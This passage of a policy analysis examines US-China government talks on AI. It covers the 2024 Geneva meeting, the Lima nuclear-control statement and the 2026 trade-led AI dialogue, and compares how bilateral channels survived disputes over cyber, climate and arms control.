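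Rush Doshi, a former White House official on China policy, said Beijing limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, gave a similar account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote that the Americans sent leading technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

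The explanation then spread. Singer, at Carnegie, said the two sides had expected different conversations. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, called the meeting a "mismatch" that had veered into politics and trade, and warned that it could happen again. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) gave the same explanation and cited only McGuire. The number of people who hold this view is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence supports it. Much of the public evidence comes from former officials of one government, who understandably prefer explanations in which the other side sent the wrong people.

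Nobody seriously disputes that the Chinese delegation raised export controls. The Chinese readout mentions them, and China-US Focus reported that Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers. The disagreement is over whether the delegation raised them because diplomats were in charge.

### Testing the explanation against the delegations

Doshi's version conflicts with both readouts, because China did send officials from technical agencies. If each Chinese body on the list sent at least one person, then at least four of the roughly nine delegates came from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written a few months after the meeting, acknowledged that the talks had included agencies that actually govern AI. It called for more chances for regulators to meet, which is a milder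 criticism than saying they were missing.

On the American side, Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy rather than on relations with China, as Project Syndicate pointed out, and they probably knew far more about AI than a typical diplomat. But their jobs were not purely technical. Chhabra's combined technology with national security, and Center's office had a mission to further American "competitive advantages". The Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, also sent officials. They may have come to talk about testing, since the department housed the government's new AI safety institute. Even so, the delegation was very well suited to hear Chinese complaints about chips.

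The American delegation also raised a political complaint, accusing China of misusing AI, as Washington had said it would. Technology officials led the delegation, but that did not keep it to technical subjects such as accidents and loss of control. Chhabra and Center were carrying out a decision their government had made before the talks, and Yang Tao was presumably doing the same.

A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, in which the problem was that the technical agencies attended but did not lead. The head of a delegation decides what to open with, how long to spend on it and who answers a question, so a CAC official who knew how to test a model may have spent seven hours listening to Yang Tao. Project Syndicate and Geopolitechs both argued that Beijing saw the meeting as mainly about relations with Washington. Project Syndicate suggested that the technical agencies did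 not lead because China's leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts.

But that makes the choice of Yang look like a result of how Chinese leaders saw the talks. If they had already decided that the talks were about China's relationship with the United States, a science ministry official in Yang's place would have had the same instructions.

### Would Beijing have raised chips anyway?

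Export controls were probably going to come up in Geneva, because Chinese officials of every rank were raising them. When Xi met Biden in Lima six months later, he complained about the controls in his opening remarks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that Chinese officials "at all levels" had raised them in public and in private, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The dispute was also getting worse in May 2024. RSIS pointed to a Reuters report that Washington might extend its controls from chips to AI software.

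A technical agency might even have pressed the point harder, since the NDRC and the industry ministry have a more direct interest in chips than diplomats do. The CAC, as the regulator, would have been the most likely of the four to keep the discussion on testing.

McGuire contrasted experts with diplomats, but he based his argument on China's motives. He thought the Chinese government worried most about falling further behind the United States and saw safety talks as a way to get technology it needed. If so, changing the delegation would make little difference. He recommended telling Beijing clearly that the talks would not cover export controls, while tightening those controls until China had more reason to negotiate. Washington had already said publicly before Geneva that the controls were not negotiable, and the Chinese delegation raised them anyway.

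Sullivan gave The Times another reason. He said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they found talk of misalignment and loss of control rather abstract because Chinese companies were focused on practical uses of AI. According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese experts agreed that the risks were distant, whereas export controls were already hurting China's AI industry.

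Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, disagreed with Sullivan, doubting that Beijing was so uninterested in advanced AI or so unaware of its risks. Their disagreement matters for where ministries place AI diplomacy. If Chinese officials sincerely found the risks abstract, more engineers on their side might have helped by explaining to Yang why the Americans were worried. More engineers would have made no difference if the officials understood the risks and talked about chips because they wanted chips.

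Chinese experts also had doubts about what a technical exchange with Washington could achieve. Geopolitechs reported that some of them thought China was ahead in regulation. Chinese companies already had to watermark AI output, show that their training data was legal and undergo safety evaluations. Congress had passed no comparable law, so the United States relied on companies' voluntary commitments, and a new president could revoke Biden's executive order on AI. If a Chinese regulator had asked what the United States could promise on behalf of its companies, Chhabra would therefore have had no good answer.

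Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, blames poor preparation, an explanation that does not depend on who led the talks. In Brookings' July 2026 podcast he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". The two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve, and he thought diplomats should have settled both beforehand. The announcements before the meeting support his view, since Washington wanted to exclude technology policy and Beijing wanted to discuss global governance. His remedy would also give diplomats more work, because a China desk is supposed to be good at aligning agendas. But if Beijing had insisted on discussing chips and Washington had refused, thorough preparation might have led to no meeting at all.

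The thin result was also partly by design. American officials had said they wanted an exchange of views and no deliverables. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, conceded that Geneva had produced nothing significant but said the two sides had identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. That fits poorly with the account that the Chinese delegation dismissed the risks. Both may have happened, in which case Yang's leadership could have affected how many of the seven hours went to chips, but neither government has published a breakdown of how the time was spent.

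### The statement on nuclear weapons

The most concrete result of the period came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account reported by Dawn. They also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the statement the most significant advance to follow from official discussions that had otherwise produced modest results.

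The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. Sullivan later wrote that the joint sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would also put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had declined as recently as that autumn to endorse a comparable commitment from a meeting in Seoul.

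aisafetychina credited the Geneva dialogue with producing the statement. The dates make that hard to accept in full. More than a year before Lima means that the negotiation had begun by about the time of the Woodside summit, six months before anyone went to Geneva. Geneva may still have helped. The officials there stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer, The Japan Times reported, although neither readout mentions nuclear weapons. Before the meeting, an American official had refused to say whether the subject would be a priority.

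Sullivan has not publicly named the people who drafted the sentence. A reporter in Lima observed that he must have negotiated it in advance and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now. He was probably closely involved. His regular counterpart, Wang Yi, was both foreign minister and head of the Party's foreign affairs office, so two of the six Chinese bodies at Geneva answered to Wang. Chhabra worked on Sullivan's staff and may have contributed. The most likely account is that a few senior people close to the presidents settled the text over many months, with specialists advising them.

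Commentators disagree about how much the two presidents conceded. Sullivan called their statement an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons to keep humans in control and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The text supports their reading, since it contains no conditions and no way to check compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A government could use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets without contradicting the statement.

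In Lima, Xi's complaint about chips did not prevent the statement. This counts against the mismatch explanation, which assumes that talks can't produce much on safety once they turn to export controls. Preparation may explain the difference better, since officials had spent a year on one sentence before Lima but took no draft agreement to Geneva. The two meetings also differed in authority, because a president can approve a sentence that a director-general cannot.

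### Why there was no second round

For a while both governments intended to meet again. Wang and Sullivan met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024 and agreed to a second round on AI "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. A month earlier, China had suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing had treated AI and arms control differently even before that suspension. It sent a delegation to Geneva although, as *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024) reported, it had declined to schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 meeting on arms control and had given no substantive reply to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks.

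The talks never resumed, and neither government has said why they failed to fix a date that autumn. Sullivan thought the Chinese leaders were sincere about the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Beijing also had an obvious reason to wait for the American election in November, which would determine whom it would be dealing with.

After Donald Trump's victory, a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the next administration would carry out what the presidents had agreed. He answered, "No, obviously not". Sullivan told Trump's incoming team that they should pick up the dialogue, but he said their view of AI was "far more laissez-faire" and they did not seem particularly interested. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

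Placement may still have made the dialogue easier to drop, as Asia Society argued. Chhabra's post would change hands with the administration, and Center held his only in an acting capacity. Career officials with a standing duty to hold the next round might have raised it with the new Secretary of State. But they would have needed his permission to hold it, and Trump's team had a different policy on AI. The department that led the Chinese side in Geneva is permanent, and there was still no second meeting.

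### Geneva and the four tests

The Geneva talks did moderately well at keeping the wider rivalry off the agenda. Both readouts concern AI throughout, and neither mentions Taiwan or tariffs, but each government used the meeting to press a grievance from that rivalry. The talks did less well in the choice of officials. Yang Tao's main job was to handle the whole relationship with the United States, including disputes. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, but AI safety was only one part of their work, which also involved competing with China.

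The delegations met in Geneva specifically for these talks, rather than on the sidelines of a summit or trade round, but they set no schedule for further meetings. An agreement to meet "at an appropriate time" lets either side put off the next meeting without cancelling anything.

The Geneva talks never became a recurring channel, and it is difficult to judge from one meeting how durable they were. No public evidence shows that a dispute over chips or Taiwan ended them, so they do not fit the usual pattern of rivalry taking over diplomacy. After the Taiwan dispute stopped the arms control talks, the AI talks survived only as a promise to meet again.

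## When a quarrel elsewhere closes a channel

In July 2024, China refused to hold more arms control talks because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. This was linkage, since the talks were not about Taiwan. Beijing had also closed channels in 2014 and 2022, and most of the important ones eventually resumed in some form. There are now enough cases to ask whether talks survived quarrels better under some offices than others.

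### Why governments link subjects

Linking subjects can help a negotiation as well as wreck it. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of subjects as something negotiators choose. Adding a subject can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or help the stronger side gain at the other's expense. Removing a subject can have any of these effects too. Sebenius warned that unexpected complexity, the cost of negotiating and the way governments are organised can all upset the calculation.

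In the example of the two invented rivals, Halvia wants Torrin to warn it whenever an AI agent escapes from a Torrin laboratory. Halvia would gain 6 points from the warnings, but Torrin would lose 2 because each one reveals a weakness. Torrin wants Halvia to lower its steel tariffs. If Halvia did, Torrin would gain 5 points and Halvia would lose 3.

| Deal | Halvia | Torrin |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | +6 | −2 |
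| Lower steel tariffs only | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |
| Both together, after steel exports collapse | +3 | −1 |

A deal on either subject alone would leave one side worse off, and that side would refuse. A deal covering both gives each side 3 points, so the two governments sign. A year later Torrin's steel exports collapse for unrelated reasons, so lower tariffs are worth only 1 point to it. (For simplicity, Halvia's figures stay the same.) Torrin now loses a point on the deal and stops sending warnings, although nothing about AI has changed.

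Suppose instead that the warnings are now worth 1 point to Torrin, because Halvia sends warnings too. The two governments could then keep the warnings going without involving steel. But then Halvia's coastguard seizes the Torrin freighter, and Torrin threatens to end the warnings unless Halvia returns the ship. If Torrin carried out the threat, it would lose 1 point and Halvia would lose 6. If keeping the ship is worth 4 points to Halvia, Halvia does better to return it. Halvia might still refuse, because Torrin could make the same threat in every later quarrel. If it refuses and Torrin carries out the threat, both lose the warnings.

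The side that values a channel less therefore has less to lose by threatening to close it. This is a problem for a government that keeps telling its rival how important the talks are.

In the steel bargain, each side offered something to get something else, whereas in the freighter quarrel, Torrin withheld cooperation that both sides wanted. China's suspensions of talks with the United States mostly resembled the freighter quarrel.

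### The cyber working group

The United States and China set up a cyber working group in April 2013 to speed up action against hacking. Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, and Dai Bing of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the group, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*. The State Department hoped to discuss international law and norms in cyberspace when the group met that July. The meeting came at a bad time, a month after Edward Snowden, a former American government contractor, told a Hong Kong newspaper that the US National Security Agency had led more than 61,000 hacking operations, with many targets in Hong Kong and mainland China.

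On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for cyber theft, and China suspended the group the same day. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied the charges and blamed the suspension on an American "lack of sincerity" about solving cyber problems through dialogue. The quarrel was about the group's own subject rather than another part of the relationship, but it began elsewhere in the American government, with prosecutors whose charges Painter's office probably had little say over.

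The group later disbanded, as Brookings noted, and different officials led its replacement. By September 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions over alleged Chinese cyber-espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). Shortly before his own trip to Washington, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party commission responsible for the police and courts. The Diplomat's *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (2015) reported that Meng brought officials from the public security, state security and justice ministries and the internet regulator.

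Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson hosted Meng's four-day visit, according to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Meng also met the FBI director and the national security adviser. Officials reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2015), and Washington set the sanctions aside for the time being.

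Two weeks later Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also created a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a separate group of senior experts to discuss norms. Johnson, Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, chaired the dialogue's first meeting on 1 December 2015.

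According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the officials adopted guidelines on what a request for help with a cybercrime should contain and how quickly the other side should answer it. They also planned an exercise in handling an incident and agreed to write procedures for a hotline before their next meeting. The State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry attended but no longer led the talks.

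The two sides held the dialogue again in Beijing in June 2016, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records a third meeting that December, so they kept to their schedule for a year.

Moving the channel to law enforcement appears to have worked. The Justice Department, whose charges had ended the first group, co-hosted the second. Its officials could answer requests for evidence themselves, and Guo's ministry ran the Chinese police. Painter and Dai would have had to pass such requests to someone else. But Xi also wanted a smooth visit in 2015, and Washington had sanctions ready, either of which could explain why China came back. Three meetings are also little evidence of whether the new dialogue would have survived another indictment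 of Chinese officers.

### The list of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August the Chinese government responded with eight measures, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

It cancelled:

- talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region
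- defence policy coordination talks
- meetings under a military agreement on safety at sea

It suspended:

- cooperation on returning illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- cooperation against transnational crime
- cooperation against drugs
- climate talks

Half of the eight channels belonged to police, prosecutors and immigration officials. Law enforcement ministries had rescued the cyber talks in 2015, but in 2022 Beijing suspended their cooperation on other subjects over a visit that had nothing to do with crime. One ministry announced the measures on behalf of the army, the police and the climate negotiators. This suggests that more senior leaders made the decision and that no ministry hosting a channel could have prevented it.

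The ministry did not explain how cancelling differed from suspending. The choice of verb apparently made little difference to military contacts, which were cancelled, or cooperation against drugs, which was suspended. Biden and Xi restored both at their Woodside summit in November 2023, about fifteen months after the list appeared. "Suspended" does sound easier to reverse, and the suspended climate talks returned first.

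### Climate

American officials tried harder to protect climate talks than talks on any other subject. In January 2021 Biden made John Kerry, a former Secretary of State, Special Presidential Envoy for Climate. Kerry's office was part of the Secretary of State's office and cost about $16.7 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the Special Presidential Envoy for Climate* (2023). But he also sat on the National Security Council's main committee and reported directly to the president. Some observers worried that this would undermine Secretary of State Antony Blinken and complicate coordination. China also had a special envoy, Xie Zhenhua, so each government had a senior official whose main job was climate.

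Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes between the United States and China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had dismissed the idea early on, according to Asia Society. *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a Reuters report from September 2021, described the same disagreement and included trade, human rights and the origins of Covid-19 among the disputes Washington hoped to leave aside.

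That month Kerry was in Tianjin to negotiate with Xie, and he asked to speak by video with Wang Yi, the foreign minister. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He said climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations", and that Washington should stop treating China as a threat and respond to two lists of Chinese demands.

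Kerry was due to speak by video the next day with Yang Jiechi, another senior foreign policy official, according to a press report quoted by Carbon Brief (2021). Kerry worked outside the China desk, but the desk's subjects still came up in his talks because Chinese leaders could raise whatever they liked with any American visitor.

The warning had little effect for nearly a year. Ten weeks after Tianjin, Kerry and Xie announced at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that their countries would work together to cut emissions. Then Pelosi visited Taiwan, and Beijing suspended the talks.

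The two envoys then went months without speaking. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reports that they talked informally in November at the next UN conference, in Egypt, and met at least three times in its first few days. Kerry insisted that these were not negotiations. He had said in October that only Biden and Xi could restart negotiations, according to *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks* (Schonhardt, 2022).

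The presidents met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and agreed to "empower key senior officials" to work on climate and other subjects. Two days later Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks had resumed. Xie later called them "candid, friendly, positive", according to AFP's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

By that count, the interruption lasted about fifteen weeks. *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, used a stricter standard. It treated Kerry's three days of negotiations in Beijing in July 2023 as the official restart, and found no visible progress in the eleven months since the suspension. Both counts are defensible, because governments can declare a channel open and then barely use it for months.

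China had returned to the climate talks by July 2023, but Wang Yi still tied them to the wider relationship. He told Kerry that climate cooperation could not "be separated from the overall environment of China-U.S. relations" and linked better relations to Taiwan, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023).

The next results came just before the Woodside summit. Kerry and Xie met for four days in California in early November 2023 and issued the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). They also started a climate working group, as *China, US to put climate working group into operation* (Hou, 2023) reported. The two sides had agreed on that group in Glasgow two years earlier.

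In the end the American side closed its own climate offices, starting with the climate envoy's office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio eliminated in April 2025 (Schonhardt, 2025, *Rubio shutters State Department climate office*). Within days the department told staff that it would also close the Office of Global Change, which oversaw American climate negotiations (Schonhardt, 2025, *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks*). Biden created the envoy's office, but the Office of Global Change was a standing part of the department, and that did not protect it under a president who opposed its work. This weakens Asia Society's argument that the Geneva AI talks ended mainly because they lacked a permanent institutional home.

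### Arms control

The arms control offices of the two foreign ministries held talks in Washington on 6 November 2023. Amber Wang reported for the South China Morning Post that these were the first such talks since July 2019, so the channel had already been idle for four years before its later suspension.

On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China would "hold off" on another round of nuclear talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists what Washington had approved since the November meeting: two packages of military electronics worth a combined $375 million, $300 million in spare parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing.

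State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller complained that China was copying Russia by refusing to discuss arms control with the United States while the two countries had other disputes, according to VOA.

Taiwan may not have been the only reason, or even the main one. Wang Qingyun (2024), in *Arms control consultations with US halted*, noted in China Daily that Lin spoke after American officials had told reporters that China had already declined another meeting. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, thought Lin's full explanation and the disappointing results of earlier talks pointed to other motives. China had also given no real answer to American proposals on nuclear risks. If Beijing had already lost interest, the arms sales gave it a public reason for suspending the talks, and stopping the sales might not have brought its diplomats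 back.

China came back slowly and in a different format. American and Chinese delegations were due to meet in Geneva in February 2026 to discuss a possible treaty among several nuclear powers, according to Reuters' *Official* (2026), though it was unclear whether these would be formal negotiations. China's disarmament ambassador had just ruled out joining negotiations with Washington and Moscow for the time being. Sebenius analysed adding parties to a negotiation in the same way as adding subjects. Bringing in Russia seems to have made a deal less attractive to China, which has far fewer warheads than either Russia or the United States.

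In November 2026, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The agreement does not quite revive the suspended talks, which had only two parties.

### Channels that stayed open

Meetings that take place as planned usually don't make news, so a list of famous suspensions makes channels look more fragile than they are.

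While the cyber group was closed, the two governments still held the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, their main annual meeting of ministers. *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* (Segal, 2015) reports that the June 2015 round produced 127 listed outcomes, none of them an agreement on cyberspace. The two militaries signed two memoranda of understanding in November 2014, six months after Washington had charged five Chinese officers. They added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. Climate cooperation also continued, and the presidents issued a joint statement on it during Xi's visit.

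The disputes over Taiwan also affected only some channels. The Foreign Ministry left trade and finance off its list in August 2022. In the spring of 2024, while Washington was approving the arms packages that China later cited, climate officials met on 8 and 9 May and AI officials met in Geneva on 14 May. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) noted that two such meetings in a week had become rare.

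Unofficial contacts also continued. According to NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, American and Chinese specialists have met several times since 2018 to discuss nuclear security, most recently in July 2026, although rivalry had derailed official work on the subject. Such meetings cannot commit a government, but some of the people involved will still know each other if official talks resume.

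### Does the host office predict survival?

| Channel | Who led it | Quarrel | Interruption | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group | Foreign ministries | Indictment of Chinese officers, May 2014 | About 18 months | New dialogue led by law enforcement and security ministries |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Foreign policy and economic ministers | Same | None | |
| Military agreements on safe encounters | Armed forces | Same | None | |
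| Military talks | Armed forces and defence ministries | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | About 15 months | Presidents agreed to restore contacts |
| Cooperation against drugs | Law enforcement agencies | Same | About 15 months | Presidents agreed to restore it |
| Climate talks | Special envoys | Same | 15 weeks, or 11 months by CSIS's standard | Same envoys, after the presidents met |
| Arms control talks | Arms control offices of the foreign ministries | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | At least 19 months | No announced return; three leaders agreed on a wider nuclear dialogue in 2026 |
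| Climate and AI talks | Climate officials; White House and foreign ministries | Arms sales to Taiwan, spring 2024 | None | |

The office that hosts a channel is a poor predictor of whether it closes. Diplomats, soldiers, police and special envoys have all lost channels. The US and Chinese militaries kept working together after the 2014 indictments of Chinese military officers, but lost three channels over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Climate talks also survived some quarrels and not others. In 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry led both the AI talks and the arms control talks, but it held the AI talks while avoiding those on arms control.

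A channel's visibility explains somewhat better whether a quarrel will close it. A government that wants to show anger needs to close a channel the public has heard of, and Beijing published its 2022 measures as a numbered list. Kerry and Xie could talk privately in Egypt while the formal talks were still suspended. But the Strategic and Economic Dialogue was the most visible channel, and China kept attending. Quiet channels may also look safer than they are, because outsiders seldom hear when one fails.

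How much the suspending side values a channel seems a better guide to whether it will close. Climate was Kerry's main concern in his dealings with China, and Washington wanted Chinese help against fentanyl and more openness about nuclear weapons. Beijing could withhold all of these while losing little itself, like Torrin when it threatened to stop the warnings. Beijing had more to lose by walking away from trade talks. But outsiders often infer how much a government values a channel from whether it closed it, which makes the explanation circular. Arms control is the most convincing case, because China had been avoiding another meeting for months before it blamed Taiwan.

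Talks may also be more vulnerable to quarrels over related subjects. Beijing suspended cyber talks in response to cyber indictments, and arms control talks in response to arms sales. If that pattern holds, a dispute over chips would endanger AI safety talks more than a dispute over fishing would. The danger would be greater if Sullivan is right that Chinese leaders feel less urgency about AI risks than Americans do, because Beijing would then lose less than Washington by suspending the talks.

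The leaders' wish to mend relations is a better predictor of when channels reopen than of which ones close. The cyber talks resumed around Xi's state visit, the climate talks after Bali, and the military and drugs channels at Woodside. Officials could have settled some of this earlier and left the announcements to their presidents. Kerry's account suggests otherwise, at least for climate. He had a direct line to Biden and was meeting Xie in person, yet he still had to wait for the two leaders.

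Bali also shows that placement might affect how soon talks resume. Biden and Xi wanted better relations in November 2022, but only one of the eight channels on the list, climate, reopened that month. Kerry and Xie were both at the conference in Egypt, had already talked informally there and had few other duties, so they could begin formal talks within two days of getting permission. Officers on a China desk would have had a dozen other disputes to deal with. But the conference would have brought climate negotiators from both countries together anyway, and Beijing may have found climate the easiest subject to be generous on. A special envoy's office probably cannot stop a rival from suspending talks, but it may help the talks restart sooner.

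## The 2026 talks led by finance and trade officials

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, Phoenix TV reported. They discussed tariffs, investment and rare earths, and held the two governments' first formal talks on AI since Geneva. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations.

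Trade officials seemed a fairly safe choice to lead AI talks because in August 2022 Beijing had left trade out when it stopped climate talks and military contacts in a dispute over Taiwan. But in 2026 many of the two governments' disputes were about tariffs, minerals and chips, and Bessent and He Lifeng handled most of those.

### Why the Treasury led

*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior administration official as saying that Bessent had the role because he and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, "are the point guys on China". By this account, he was chosen because the talks were with China rather than because they were about AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led for the United States when governments discussed AI at a Group of 20 gathering in North Carolina that month. With China, the Treasury was doing work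 that might otherwise have gone to the State Department's China desk.

Bessent knew the AI companies. He had helped calm a dispute between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon. In June he stood beside Trump at a Group of Seven press conference about coordinating AI standards. According to Curi and Caputo, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. Their trust could help in talks with Beijing, because much of what Washington knows about AI accidents comes from the companies that had them.

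Bessent was already speaking for the United States on AI at the Beijing summit in May. In an interview recorded for CNBC, he said the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He thought Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. Someone who believes this has a reason to restrict China's access to chips while holding safety talks, since the restrictions protect that lead.

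According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the opposite, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations are self-serving.

Beijing considered other leaders before choosing He Lifeng, who was already Bessent's counterpart on trade. The two men had met near Seoul just before the May summit, so they already knew each other by September.

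### What the two governments agreed in September

After the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism and wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Greer said American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions. The Business Times also reported that a working group would continue the discussions the next day.

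Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) described the same day as a round of economic and trade talks. Lü Ningsi, a commentator for Phoenix TV, noticed that the Americans were publicizing specific results while the Chinese did little more than confirm that an AI dialogue had taken place. He thought Beijing wanted to avoid committing to details too early. People familiar with the plans had told Curi and Caputo that the agenda would stay flexible, so AI may have taken up most of the eight hours or only one.

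The presidents met in Washington later that week. The official American text is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it says the two countries established the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

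The passage doesn't list the offices that will run the dialogue or the risks they will discuss. The two governments were more precise about trade. They set up a Board of Trade, which reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. It held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

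CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Whose dialogue is it?

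China's ministries have described the talks differently. The Commerce Ministry placed the New York dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. On 24 September, it said follow-up work would also take place under that mechanism, according to the statement carried by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

Four days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun instead referred to exchanges with Washington through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". Asked whether that dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said the United Nations should be the main channel. He also called exchanges with the United States "integral to the vision" of a constructive relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This resembles Wang Yi's position on climate, that cooperation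 on one subject is part of the whole relationship.

The ministries may count the meetings differently. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry called Geneva the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Commerce Ministry called New York the first, and the two statements are consistent only if the Commerce Ministry meant the first under the trade mechanism. The White House also seems to have counted New York as part of the new dialogue, since it promised a "next exchange".

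These descriptions are compatible, since two governments can hold an intergovernmental dialogue during a trade round. The difference would matter if trade talks broke down. If the AI talks are part of the trade mechanism, suspending that mechanism would probably stop them too. If they are separate, Beijing could still send a science minister or an arms control official to an AI meeting without He Lifeng.

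By November the Commerce Ministry's account appeared closer to what was happening. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda, participants and subjects.

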